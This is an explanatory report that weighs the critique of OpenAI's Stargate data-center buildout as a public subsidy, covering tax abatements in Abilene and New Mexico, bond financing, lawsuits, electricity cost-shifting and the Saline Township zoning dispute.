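# The critique of Stargate as a public subsidy for concentrated power

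## What is Stargate, and what do its critics argue?

Stargate is a program to build data centers for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. These buildings house the specialized computer chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle announced the program at the White House in January 2025, with a goal of investing $500 billion over four years. Its critics argue that buildouts of this kind amount to a public subsidy for a handful of firms. "Subsidy" here means any transfer of value from the public to a company, including forgone taxes, cheap credit and guarantees as well as cash.

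### The program

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), issued jointly with OpenAI on January 21, describes a new company with four initial equity funders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. The partners promised to deploy $100 billion immediately. They announced no government money, but President Trump presented the venture himself and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said executive orders would follow to make sure the new sites had enough energy.

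By September 2025 the partners were using the name Stargate more loosely. When they announced five more sites, they called it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025). In practice the name had come to cover many separate contracts, and the builders and owners differed from site to site. A subsidy "to Stargate" may therefore not go to OpenAI, because a tax break goes to whichever company owns the building or the equipment.

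At the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle rents it, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and OpenAI uses the computers through Oracle's cloud service. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Related Digital is developing another in Saline, Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI; a photograph in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, shows a protest against it in July 2026. SoftBank and OpenAI are partners at Lordstown, Ohio, and in Milam County, Texas, where SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy supplies the powered site. MediaJustice's *The Stargate Project*, an advocacy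 group's critical fact sheet, lists these six sites and a seventh in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

Most of Stargate's planned capacity still appears to be unfinished in late 2026, though the amount running is harder to state than the amount planned. The partners measure capacity in gigawatts of electric power. According to MediaJustice, a campus with a peak demand of one gigawatt uses as much electricity in a year as 1.8 million people. In September 2025 the plans came to nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion. The Abilene site was already doing early training work, and MediaJustice counted at least two of its eight buildings as fully operational late that year. SoftBank expected the Lordstown site to start in 2026. Epoch AI still classed the New Mexico site as under construction in September 2026. The Shackelford County site was also under construction that November, when Texas approved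 a gas plant of about 2.6 gigawatts for it. According to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026), the plant's earlier permit had covered less than half of the campus's needs.

OpenAI's data center plans are still changing. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, which SB Energy will own and operate. The first 800 megawatts are expected in 2028. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, does not describe the campus as a Stargate site, though OpenAI and SoftBank, two of Stargate's original partners, are on opposite sides of the lease. After the November 2026 elections, in which candidates who wanted curbs on data centers did well, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing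 revising its capacity expectations for the following year.

### *Artificial Power* and the people behind it

The fullest statement of the critique is *Artificial Power*, by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the power of technology companies, published it on June 3, 2025. The first of its four chapters challenges the ideas that make the present course of AI look inevitable, and the second describes how the largest firms profit from that course. The third collects cases in which the authors believe AI systems have failed the public, and the fourth offers a plan for organizers and policymakers. Stargate appears in only a few passages, as an example of something the authors see across the industry.

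*Artificial Power* draws on news reports, company statements, government documents and other people's research, and offers no new dataset. For tax breaks, it relies on Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies. For electricity prices, it relies on a study by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of how utilities pass costs to their customers. Its claims are therefore about as strong as their sources, and it cannot settle how much public money any one Stargate site receives. It is also a campaigning document, with a declared aim of building a movement against the industry's current direction.

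Brennan and colleagues thank some fifty people for "contributions and feedback". Among them are the well-known industry critics Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Center, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and Meredith Whittaker of Signal. Those thanked do not necessarily endorse every claim, and at least one has since described Stargate in quite different terms, as discussed below.

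The label "AI ethics scholars" also fits the list only loosely, if it suggests philosophers who examine algorithms. The list includes lawyers, political economists, union organizers and Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, who studies public finance. That breadth is appropriate because Brennan and colleagues set aside whether ChatGPT is useful and ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, which has more to do with ownership and public budgets than with how a model behaves.

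### The argument, step by step

Taken apart, the case has five premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others.

1. Building ever-larger AI systems is a choice, and it favors firms already rich in computing power. "The pursuit of scale was a choice", the authors write, and it left a few large companies in control of the market. Bigger models need more chips, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon own much of the cloud capacity that smaller developers must rent.

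2. Governments support this choice with tax breaks, credit, land and permits. The authors call the whole package AI industrial policy: financial and regulatory support meant to expand a national AI industry. They count at least thirty-two states with tax subsidies for data centers, and note that the Department of Energy has identified sixteen federal sites for rapid construction.

3. Residents and ratepayers carry costs. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices. If a utility builds for a data center that then leaves or never opens, they may pay for the equipment, and the authors put the average minimum contract for such large customers at only two years.

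4. National-security language justifies the support and deflects scrutiny. If AI is a race with China, a tax break looks like defense policy and a regulation looks like a gift to a rival.

5. So the public underwrites private power.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that public investment in AI infrastructure is "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for the bets of AI firms. A hedge limits the loss when a bet goes wrong. They argue that if demand for AI grows, the companies keep the profits and the control, and if it collapses, the public is left with power lines and unpaid bills. This is why the second chapter is titled "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The argument does not depend on AI failing, and Brennan and colleagues call their fight worthwhile "whether or not the technology even works well". But in mid-2025 they also thought that profit-making uses of AI were not "even on the horizon",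 and much of their urgency about bailouts depends on that separate claim.

The second and third premises can be checked against the record, contract by contract. The first is a judgment about technology, and the critics' own evidence for it is mixed. Their main example of another path is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to leading American models with far less computing power. Yet they concede that the advances behind R1 still depend on scale, and that cheaper models may raise demand. They also present Stargate as the industry responding to DeepSeek's success by committing even more to scale. The timing does not support this well, since construction in Texas had already begun when the partners announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, the same month R1 unsettled the markets.

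Stargate also fits the first premise awkwardly because it gave OpenAI a source of computing power other than Microsoft, until then its exclusive supplier, which could be called competition. Brennan and colleagues respond that under the revised partnership Microsoft kept a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue and access to its intellectual property. Those terms are reasonable evidence that Microsoft still profits from OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it controls the data centers.

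They write only briefly and rather loosely about Stargate itself. In one passage they cite "the Stargate deal" as a case of industrial policy that underwrites investment, but they don't name a public payment. In another they write that it "arguably cements monopoly dominance by a cartel of US-based firms". However, two of the four equity funders are not American. A cartel is also usually a group of rivals that fix prices or divide a market, whereas Stargate's partners are largely one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Concentration, which does not require collusion, better describes the authors' concern.

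To reach the fifth premise, critics must also show that public support and local costs outweigh what the public gets back in taxes, wages and services. Only then is there a net transfer to the firms. It also matters whether the companies would have built anyway, because a tax break that didn't change their decision only loses the treasury money.

### Where the critics part ways

The clearest disagreement comes from Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society, one of the people whom *Artificial Power* thanks. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) calls Stargate a private venture that "does not involve public funds". This appears to contradict AI Now's parenthesis about the Stargate deal. Chen's account of derisking partly reconciles the two. Derisking is government action that makes a private investment safer, such as loan guarantees, purchase commitments or faster permits. In most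 industrial policy, the state derisks a project because private money is too scarce. Chen argues that private money is plentiful for AI data centers, and that the state instead provides certainty by opening federal land, easing environmental review and promising financial support. The public then shares the risks without a matching way to share the rewards.

Even so, Chen's phrase "does not involve public funds" is too broad if it covers state and local taxes, because the Abilene project involves a tax abatement, an agreement to waive part of a property's tax for a set number of years. The sentence is safest read as a statement about federal cash at the launch.

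The critics disagree more deeply about what should happen next. Brennan and colleagues argue that nobody can fight what they call tech oligarchy "without rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". Chen wants to keep the state's extraordinary power and redirect it toward innovation that workers help to steer. He records one case in which the US government did take a share of a company it supported, buying 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. He does not admire that policy as a whole, but the purchase shows that public support can come with ownership.

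Yau, Haugen and colleagues, in the Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), are closer to Chen on the role of government. They describe federal support for AI as a "corporate takeover of state capacity" and object to the lack of public control over economic planning. They even cite the data center boom as proof that large infrastructure can be built quickly when the goals of government and capital align.

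MediaJustice focuses on Stargate's local effects. Four of the seven sites it lists are in Texas and New Mexico, and it objects to approvals made under non-disclosure agreements, lost tax revenue, power bills, and water use in a drought-prone region. It calls Stargate a "public-private initiative", while Chen calls it private. They differ partly because MediaJustice looks at the project locally, and a county that has just waived taxes for a data center is unlikely to regard it as purely private. The fact sheet needs some care as a source because it gives Stargate's planned power as 10 megawatts, a thousandth of the real figure.

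If the companies paid full taxes and the whole cost of power at every site, some of these arguments would weaken more than others. Much of MediaJustice's case would weaken, but not the part about water and secrecy. Chen would still ask who sets the direction of innovation. AI Now's first premise would be unaffected, because a firm that pays all its bills can still dominate a market.

### The supporters' case

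Supporters first point out that SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX put up the initial equity, and Chen agrees. The Ohio lease of August 2026 is a stronger example for them than the launch was. Deutscher reports that the chipmaker Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus with its credit. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant is found, which could cost up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. If those terms hold, Nvidia would absorb much of the loss that "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" assigns to the public.

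The January 2025 announcement promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, while Trump put the figure at 100,000 the same day. In September 2025 the partners expected over 25,000 onsite jobs from the Oracle sites and a possible expansion at Abilene. For the Ohio campus, OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 lasting ones, a ratio of fourteen to one. The construction jobs would provide real work for the region, but only until the campus is built.

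The third argument is about national strength. SoftBank and OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI" and help to protect the United States and its allies. They did not name China, but the rivalry is plain in OpenAI's program for data centers abroad, which Chen describes as offering a "democratic" alternative to Chinese technology. On this view, the United States needs the scale that AI Now calls a choice in order to stay ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the domestic case in September 2025 when he said that AI can fulfill its promise only if "we build the compute to power it".

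By late 2026 OpenAI had also responded to the complaint about costs. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, from November 5, argues that more computing capacity makes AI cheaper and available to more people, and that host communities should have a clear say. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company repeated a pledge to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, promised financial assurances in case a project falls through, and asked lawmakers to require developers to cover their electricity costs.

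## Does public money go to Stargate?

Public money does go to Stargate, mostly as taxes that state and local governments have agreed not to collect. There is much less evidence of federal cash. Some kinds of support are further along than others.

| Kind of support | Where Stargate stands |
|---|---|
| Federal grants | Could receive them under a 2025 executive order; none at the launch |
| Federal loans and guarantees | Could receive them under the same order; OpenAI has pointed to lending programs for power lines |
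| Tax credit for chip factories, widened to data centers | OpenAI has asked for it |
| General federal tax and tariff rules | Available to any firm that buys the equipment |
| State sales-tax exemptions | Approved in New Mexico; open to large data centers in Texas |
| Local property-tax relief | Approved in Abilene, Taylor County and Doña Ana County |

### Federal support

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to provide financial support for qualifying data center projects. This support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which commit a buyer to purchase a project's output for a set time. The order also requires agencies to identify existing programs that could fund this support. When Chen wrote in 2026, the White House science office had not announced what form the aid would take.

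The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored full first-year depreciation, a general tax rule, already in force, that lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. If a company buys $1 billion of chips, the deduction cuts its first-year tax by $210 million at the 21 percent corporate rate, whereas deductions spread evenly over five years would save $42 million a year. The total tax saving is the same, so the company gains only from the timing, which is worth about $26 million at 7 percent interest. A company needs taxable profits to use the deduction quickly. At the New Mexico site, the direct benefit would go to Oracle, which owns the chips, rather than to OpenAI.

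Computer equipment is also exempt from tariffs, which Chen treats as indirect government spending of an estimated $19 billion for 2025. That figure covers importers across the economy, and it depends on the baseline. Data center builders benefited greatly compared with a world in which every import pays the new tariffs, but compared with the year before, they were only spared a new tax.

In a letter to the White House science office dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI proposed that the administration work with Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories created by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. OpenAI wanted the credit to cover AI data centers and more of the chip supply chain, and argued that this would "de-risk early investment". It also named Energy and Agriculture Department programs that could help finance transmission lines. A tax credit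 is worth far more than faster depreciation because it reduces the tax bill itself. The 2025 tax law set this credit at 35 percent, so $10 billion of eligible spending would cut the tax bill by $3.5 billion. The 2022 act limited the credit to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and widening it would require a new act of Congress.

### Abilene

Texas exempts the equipment and electricity of large data centers from its 6.25 percent state sales tax. A project can qualify with $200 million of investment and 20 jobs, far below Stargate's scale. *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (Good Jobs First, 2025) reported that in less than two years, Texas had raised its estimate of the exemption's 2025 cost for all data centers in the state from $130 million to $1 billion. If a campus like Abilene bought $30 billion of exempt equipment, it would save almost $1.9 billion in state sales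 tax, and the city would have no say in the exemption.

No Texas statute gives data centers an automatic property tax break, according to the Compute Law Blog, so each developer must negotiate with local governments. The tax applies to servers and generators as well as land and buildings. Abilene's agreement with Crusoe waives 85 percent of the city's property tax for ten years on a targeted investment of $3.5 billion and requires 357 permanent jobs.

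The table shows this at an illustrative tax rate of 1 percent. The first column uses the investment target, and the others use much lower values from the first phase.

| | $3.5 billion target | $419 million valuation | $200 million valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax before the waiver | $35 million | $4.2 million | $2 million |
| Waived | $29.75 million | $3.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Paid | $5.25 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |

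At the full target, the city would give up about $83,000 a year for each required job. The true tax rate would change the dollar amounts but not the ratio. Under an 85 percent waiver, the city gives up $5.67 for every dollar it collects.

Oracle disputed the $200 million valuation as too high. That figure probably covers only real estate. In its *State of the Appraisal* slides for the Abilene school district, the Central Appraisal District of Taylor County valued the land, a partly built turbine and buildings that were 41 percent complete at $196.4 million for 2025. It valued mechanical and electrical equipment at another $222.3 million, for a total of $418.7 million. The site was unfinished, and its value will rise as the operators install chips.

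The appraisers depreciate the equipment over ten years, the same length as the city's tax waiver, so much of the original equipment will be worth little by the time the full tax applies. The city's later revenue will depend heavily on whether the operators replace that equipment and how the agreement treats the replacements.

The city's waiver does not cover school taxes. Texas has barred school districts from signing abatements of this kind since 2001, and the appraisal figures suggest that the data center is on the school tax roll. The school district gained about $605 million of new property in Taylor County in 2025, of which $559 million was taxable. If that total includes the data center, most of its $419 million must be taxable, because the rest of the new property was worth only $186 million. The 85 percent figure leaves out these school taxes, which benefit the public.

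Some reports give the length of the tax abatement as ten years and others as 20 because the city and the county have separate agreements. The city's lasts ten years. Taylor County, which taxes the same property separately, approved a 20-year abatement, according to KTTZ's *Panel tackles persistent concerns around Abilene's AI boom* (2026).

Local officials expect far more revenue than the table shows because they count a much larger project. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) describes eight buildings and $47 billion of investment. It estimates property tax revenue of $22.6 million a year for the city and $18 million for the county over 20 years. The city's share would equal 32 percent of its current property tax budget, a figure that Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* repeats as "up to 32%". Oracle estimates $30 million a year for Abilene.

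These sums would matter a great deal to a city of about 126,000 people. But the Development Corporation, whose job is to attract such projects, does not give the taxable value or tax rate behind its estimate. If the $22.6 million is what remains after an 85 percent waiver, the city would be giving up about $128 million a year.

The job estimates are further apart. Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Development Corporation expects 400, or 50 per building. The tax break requires only the 357 jobs in the agreement.

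Officials have defended the deal on two grounds. *In Abilene, Stargate Project Puts AI Boom Ahead of Human Health*, a Texas Observer opinion piece against the project, critically quotes former city manager Robert Hanna as saying that Abilene has to "scratch and fight" for investment. At the panel KTTZ covered, Taylor County Judge Phil Crowley, who heads the county government, said that Texas counties have little power to regulate data centers, so an abatement agreement is their only way to gain any control over one. That is a fair description of a county's position, but it means that the county gives up tax revenue in exchange for authority that the state legislature could grant without that loss.

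### The $165 billion of bonds in New Mexico

Doña Ana County commissioners authorized $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus at Santa Teresa. A county issues such bonds in its own name for a private project, but normally only the developer repays them. The county is not lending the $165 billion, although the figure makes its support look larger than it is.

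1. The county authorizes bonds up to the total investment planned over the life of the project. According to the New Mexico Legislature's *Data Centers*, a slide presentation, that means $21 billion of real estate and $144 billion of furniture, fixtures and equipment.
2. In deals of this type, the developer or a related company normally buys the bonds. The developer's side is then both lender and borrower, which explains the headline of Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt*.
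3. The county takes legal title to the campus and leases it back to the company. The rent covers the payments on the bonds.
4. New Mexico's constitution exempts county property from property tax. The exemption lasts as long as the bonds are outstanding, up to 30 years, as *The County Industrial Revenue Bond Act*, a set of county rules, explains. Equipment bought through the bonds can also escape gross receipts tax, New Mexico's version of a sales tax.
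5. When the bonds mature, the company takes back the property.

The developer, STACK Infrastructure, tells residents in *Project Jupiter Investing in Doña Ana's Future* (2025) that the county "does not spend taxpayer money and does not take on debt". That narrow claim is correct, but the project still receives a subsidy in the form of a tax exemption, and the bonds are the legal means of granting it.

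The developer will pay $12 million a year, or $360 million over 30 years, in place of property tax. KUNM's *Project Jupiter pits demand for data against New Mexico's finite natural resources* puts this at less than 1 percent of the $165 billion in bonds. That comparison makes the deal sound worse than it is, because nobody would owe $165 billion in tax. The useful comparison is with the property tax the developer would otherwise owe.

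The New Mexico Legislature's slides allow a rough estimate of the waived tax. They list the 1,200 empty acres at $4,025 each and the current tax at $55,427 a year, an effective rate of about 1.15 percent. At that rate, $21 billion of real estate would owe about $241 million a year. The $12 million payment is 5 percent of that, which matches the "95% abatement" on the slides. The waived tax on real estate alone would be about $229 million a year once everything is built, or as much as $6.9 billion over 30 years if values held steady.

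The payment appears to include nothing for the equipment, which makes up most of the investment. The property tax on it is harder to estimate than the gross receipts exemption, because the operators will install the equipment in stages and it loses value quickly. At the state's gross receipts rate of 4.875 percent, tax on $144 billion of purchases would come to about $7 billion, though a project paying full tax might well buy less.

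New Mexico's exemption also covers more local taxes than the Abilene agreement does. Because the county owns the property on paper, the exemption applies to every local body that taxes it, including the Gadsden school district, which receives 46 percent of the tax on the empty land. The schools' loss depends on how the governments divide the $12 million.

In county documents, the developers also promise about 750 full-time jobs paying $75,000 to $100,000, though KUNM found it unclear how the county could enforce a pledge to prioritize local hiring. Documents that bind the developers limit water use to 60,000 gallons a day, according to *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025).

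The county has since questioned whether the developers are keeping to the terms. In June 2026 its economic development director told commissioners that the project had failed to submit quarterly job reports (Salas, 2026, *Project Jupiter 'out of compliance' says Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*). On October 27 the commissioners voted 5-0 to authorize a formal notice of potential breach of the bond agreements. According to *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice* (Willis, 2026), the dispute concerns Oracle's plan to connect to the utility El Paso Electric after a commitment that the campus would generate its own power.

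### The lawsuits over the vote

The commissioners approved the bonds 4-1 on September 19, 2025. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who represents part of the area, complained in WNYC's *Worries over water* that constituents had known of the proposal "for less than a month". Opponents filed two lawsuits on October 17.

Vivian Fuller and Jose Saldana Jr., who work for the community group Empowerment Congress, brought one of the lawsuits over Project Jupiter with the New Mexico Environmental Law Center. They argue that the application was incomplete, so the commissioners could not weigh the project's effects as the law requires. The county called the case an improper attempt to stop legislation that the plaintiffs dislike. In March 2026 Judge Jennifer DeLaney refused to dismiss it and ordered the county to hand over its full record of the decision, according to the Albuquerque Journal's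 *Judge: Project Jupiter lawsuit to proceed*. Lawyers for the developers, who wanted to join the case, told DeLaney that the developers had already invested hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Project Jupiter's build site* (2026).

Derrick Pacheco, a Las Cruces resident who used ChatGPT to help write the complaint, filed the other October suit. A judge dismissed it on June 23, 2026, but allowed Pacheco to refile (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico judge dismisses Jupiter data center suit*).

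The Environmental Law Center filed another case in February 2026, alleging that the commissioners broke the state's Open Meetings Act by going into closed session shortly before the vote without properly stating the subject. The commissioners approved a more specific motion in October 2025 to fix the problem, but the center considers that motion inadequate. This suit threatens the money more directly because the center is asking the court to void two financing ordinances and order the return of any funds already distributed, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing*.

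Both of the center's cases were still pending when Bowling reported on them in late June 2026. That month the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government also sued for county emails about the project (Clark, 2026, *New Mexico Foundation For Open Government Files Lawsuit For Release Of Communications*). The state Supreme Court unanimously rejected two challenges in September, but KUNM's *FRI: New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) describes those as disputes over regulatory proceedings, so the rulings did not settle whether the bond vote was lawful.

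### Would the data centers have come anyway?

If Abilene's data center would have come anyway, the waiver costs the city $29.75 million a year at the full target. If the waiver persuaded the developer to come, the city gains $5.25 million. The New Mexico Legislature's slides use both baselines, full tax on the campus for the "95% abatement" and empty land for the comparison between $12 million and $55,427.

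Nobody can observe the alternative, but it is possible to say how likely the waiver must be to have decided the matter. Call that probability *p*. Counting only the tax covered by the agreement, Abilene breaks even when

*p* × $5.25 million = (1 − *p*) × $29.75 million,

which gives *p* = 85 percent. The break-even probability always equals the share of tax waived, so for the real estate at Project Jupiter it is 95 percent.

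Independent research puts the usual probability far lower. Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center, reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that typical incentives decide between 2 and 25 percent of the investments that receive them. The political scientist Nathan Jensen studied a former Texas program that cut school taxes for large investments, and estimated in *Bargaining and the effectiveness of economic development incentives* (2018) that at least 85 percent of the projects would have gone to Texas without it.

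These averages may not apply well to Stargate. Its tax breaks are unusually large, and equipment makes up so much of a data center's cost that equipment taxes could well affect the choice between two suitable sites. But few places can supply a gigawatt of power quickly, and a company that has found one has less reason to leave over taxes.

Companies have made conflicting statements about whether incentives decide where they build. Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, told the New Mexico court that the incentives were a prerequisite for Project Jupiter, but it was defending them and so had an interest in saying this. Brennan and colleagues cite a Microsoft executive who said that tax incentives had not decided the location of any of the company's sites. This is more persuasive because it runs against Microsoft's interest in receiving incentives, though it isn't direct evidence about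 Oracle or Crusoe. Meta's data center in Louisiana, another of their cases, is better evidence that incentives matter. The state passed a sales-tax exemption for data centers in 2024, and Meta announced its $10 billion site there later that year, though this sequence does not prove that the exemption decided the location.

Besides the tax from the agreement, a data center that would not otherwise have come also brings wages, school taxes and other business. At Bartik's upper figure of 25 percent, Abilene would break even on the $3.5 billion project if those extra benefits, minus the cost of public services, were worth about $84 million a year. That is hard to reach with wages from 357 permanent jobs alone. School taxes would help a good deal, while pollution and higher rents would reduce the total.

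A tax abatement is in one respect safer for the public than AI Now's wider argument implies. Brennan and colleagues call AI industrial policy "akin to industry bailouts", but a city that waives tax on a data center does not have to rescue it, and it gives up no tax if the developer never builds. By contrast, loans and guarantees, which Stargate's sites could still receive from the federal government, cost the public most when a project fails.

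The answer also depends on whose budget is considered. A tax break that draws a campus to Abilene from another town benefits Abilene, but it does little for the country if the campus would have been built somewhere in the United States anyway. Local officials can therefore be right that a tax break paid off for their town, even if AI Now is right that such breaks collectively mostly transfer money from the public to the companies.

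## Who pays for the electricity, water and local disruption, and how have residents responded?

A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills even if it gets no tax break, because the utility may charge other customers for part of what it spends to serve the data center. Critics call this cost shifting.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility that takes on a gigawatt-scale customer has to build a substation and power lines, and often power plants too. It pays for them up front and recovers the money over decades through its rates, plus a profit that state regulators allow. Regulators divide these costs among households, businesses and factories by formula, so everyone pays for some of the new equipment. The data center pays its share under either a published rate or a special contract that it negotiates with the utility. If those payments don't cover what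 the utility spent, or the data center closes early, the utility can ask regulators to let it collect the rest from its other customers.

Brennan and colleagues rely on *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a review of nearly 50 regulatory cases by Martin and Peskoe of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative. Martin and Peskoe argue that utilities offer special contracts to attract technology companies and may then raise other customers' rates to make up for the discounts. Regulators tend to approve these contracts without a hearing in which outside parties can examine the documents and question witnesses, and utilities keep many of the terms confidential. This is good evidence that utilities can shift costs to other customers and that outsiders would struggle to notice, but the study does not measure how much utilities have shifted.

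*Artificial Power* reports that six rate increases in less than two years raised household bills in Georgia by 37 percent, but it is mostly wrong to say this was "due to additional power demand from Georgia data centers". Most of the increase had other causes. Georgia Power was charging customers for two new reactors at its Vogtle nuclear plant, which added about $14 a month to a typical household bill. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than double the original budget. In 2023 the company also began to recover about $2 billion in fuel costs from a period of high gas prices, which added roughly $16 a month. Data centers may well raise Georgia's bills later, since regulators approved about 10 gigawatts of new capacity in December 2025, mostly to serve them.

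Utilities and developers reply that a large customer can lower everyone's bills, because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average cost of 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 2 billion. The average falls to 9.2 cents if serving the data center costs an extra $100 million, but rises to 10.8 cents if it costs an extra $300 million.

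Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found some support for this reply in 2025. Across US states between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices generally fell after inflation where demand grew most, and tended to rise where it shrank. That is evidence against the idea that growth always raises bills. But state averages don't measure the effect on households whose utility takes on one enormous customer, and growth is cheapest when it can use existing plants and lines, whereas a gigawatt campus usually needs new ones.

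Data centers can also raise prices through the wholesale market, which no single contract controls. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of those payments for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Customers across the region share that cost, including those who live far from any data center.

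### How Saline Township lost its vote

Of these disputes, the one over the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, has the most detailed public record. Goldman (2026), in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, traces the project to February 2025, when Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office contacted OpenAI about a site in the state. Whitmer later met by video with Sam Altman, the utility DTE and the developer Related Digital. By May, months before the proposal reached the township, Related Digital had a deal to buy the land.

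Residents put up signs and spoke against the plan at public meetings before the township decided anything. In September the planning commission refused to rezone 575 acres of farmland, and the township board then voted 4–1 to reject the plan. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging exclusionary zoning, which means shutting out a legitimate use of land without good reason. The township was vulnerable to this claim because it had no industrial land.

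Kelly Marion, the township clerk, cast the only vote in favor. She told Goldman that she did not want a data center but doubted the township could win in court. She said its insurer would pay for only part of the legal defense, and that if the township lost, homeowners might each have owed tens of thousands of dollars.

The board soon settled, with every member except the supervisor, Jim Marion, approving the terms after more than two hours in closed session, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The court-approved agreement of October 15 provided $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund (Planet Detroit, 2025). It also limited water use, noise and expansion. The $14 million total was about fourteen times the township's annual budget, but less than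 0.1% of the $16 billion that Related Digital later said the campus would cost.

Residents have had little success since. In Michigan, a rezoning can lead to a referendum, but the settlement let construction begin without rezoning. The board rezoned the land on January 14, 2026, citing a court order, then reversed the decision two weeks later. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) explains that the reversal left residents with nothing to vote on, while the settlement still allowed the project. In February, a judge refused to let Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road, join the original lawsuit to challenge the settlement. The judge said Haushalter had acted too late and that the settlement would be hard to undo.

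David Landry, the township's lawyer in the case, defends the settlement by saying that a town needs a reason to refuse a project beyond not wanting it. That is a fair account of the law, so the township lost its veto mainly because of state zoning rules and the cost of a lawsuit, rather than because of a subsidy. But it also supports the critics' wider complaint about power, since only the developer could afford a long case.

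In July 2026, Oracle sought a 12-year tax abatement on the Saline Township data center, whose estimated cost had risen above $43 billion, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). The board changed its position that month and granted the full exemption. The township had voted against the data center, then signed a settlement to end a lawsuit. Landry said that the settlement required the exemption, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

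### What the power contracts protect

On October 31, 2025, DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, to approve two special contracts for the campus, which will need up to 1.4 gigawatts. The customer is Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary also involved in New Mexico.

The best public account of the costs comes from opponents of the contracts, who drew on DTE's filings. The table is based on the *Brief of Appellants* (2026) by the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club. "All customers" includes the data center.

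| Item | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | $300 million | The site's owner advances $40 million; all customers pay the rest |
| Transmission upgrades | $200 million | All customers |
| Batteries | Confidential | The data center |
| Extra fuel and purchased power | No figure given | All customers |
| Extra renewable power | No figure given | All customers |

The substation and transmission upgrades would add about $65 million to DTE's charges in the first year, before tax effects. DTE argues that the data center's payments toward its fixed costs will outweigh all of these costs, and that the net benefit to other customers will grow from near zero in 2026 to almost $300 million in 2029. Spread evenly over DTE's roughly 2.3 million electric customers, the upgrade charges would come to about $28 each in the first year, and the net benefit to about $130 each in 2029.

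Oracle (2025) tells residents that it will contribute about $300 million annually by 2029–2030, and the commission's spokesman has called this "annual savings". But DTE projects that the benefit will peak at that amount and start to shrink in 2030. DTE also assumed about 1.8 gigawatts of new solar power in its model, although it estimated that it would need 3.2 gigawatts to meet the state's renewable energy rules for this customer with solar alone. There may be a good reason for the difference, but outsiders can't check it because DTE has not published the model.

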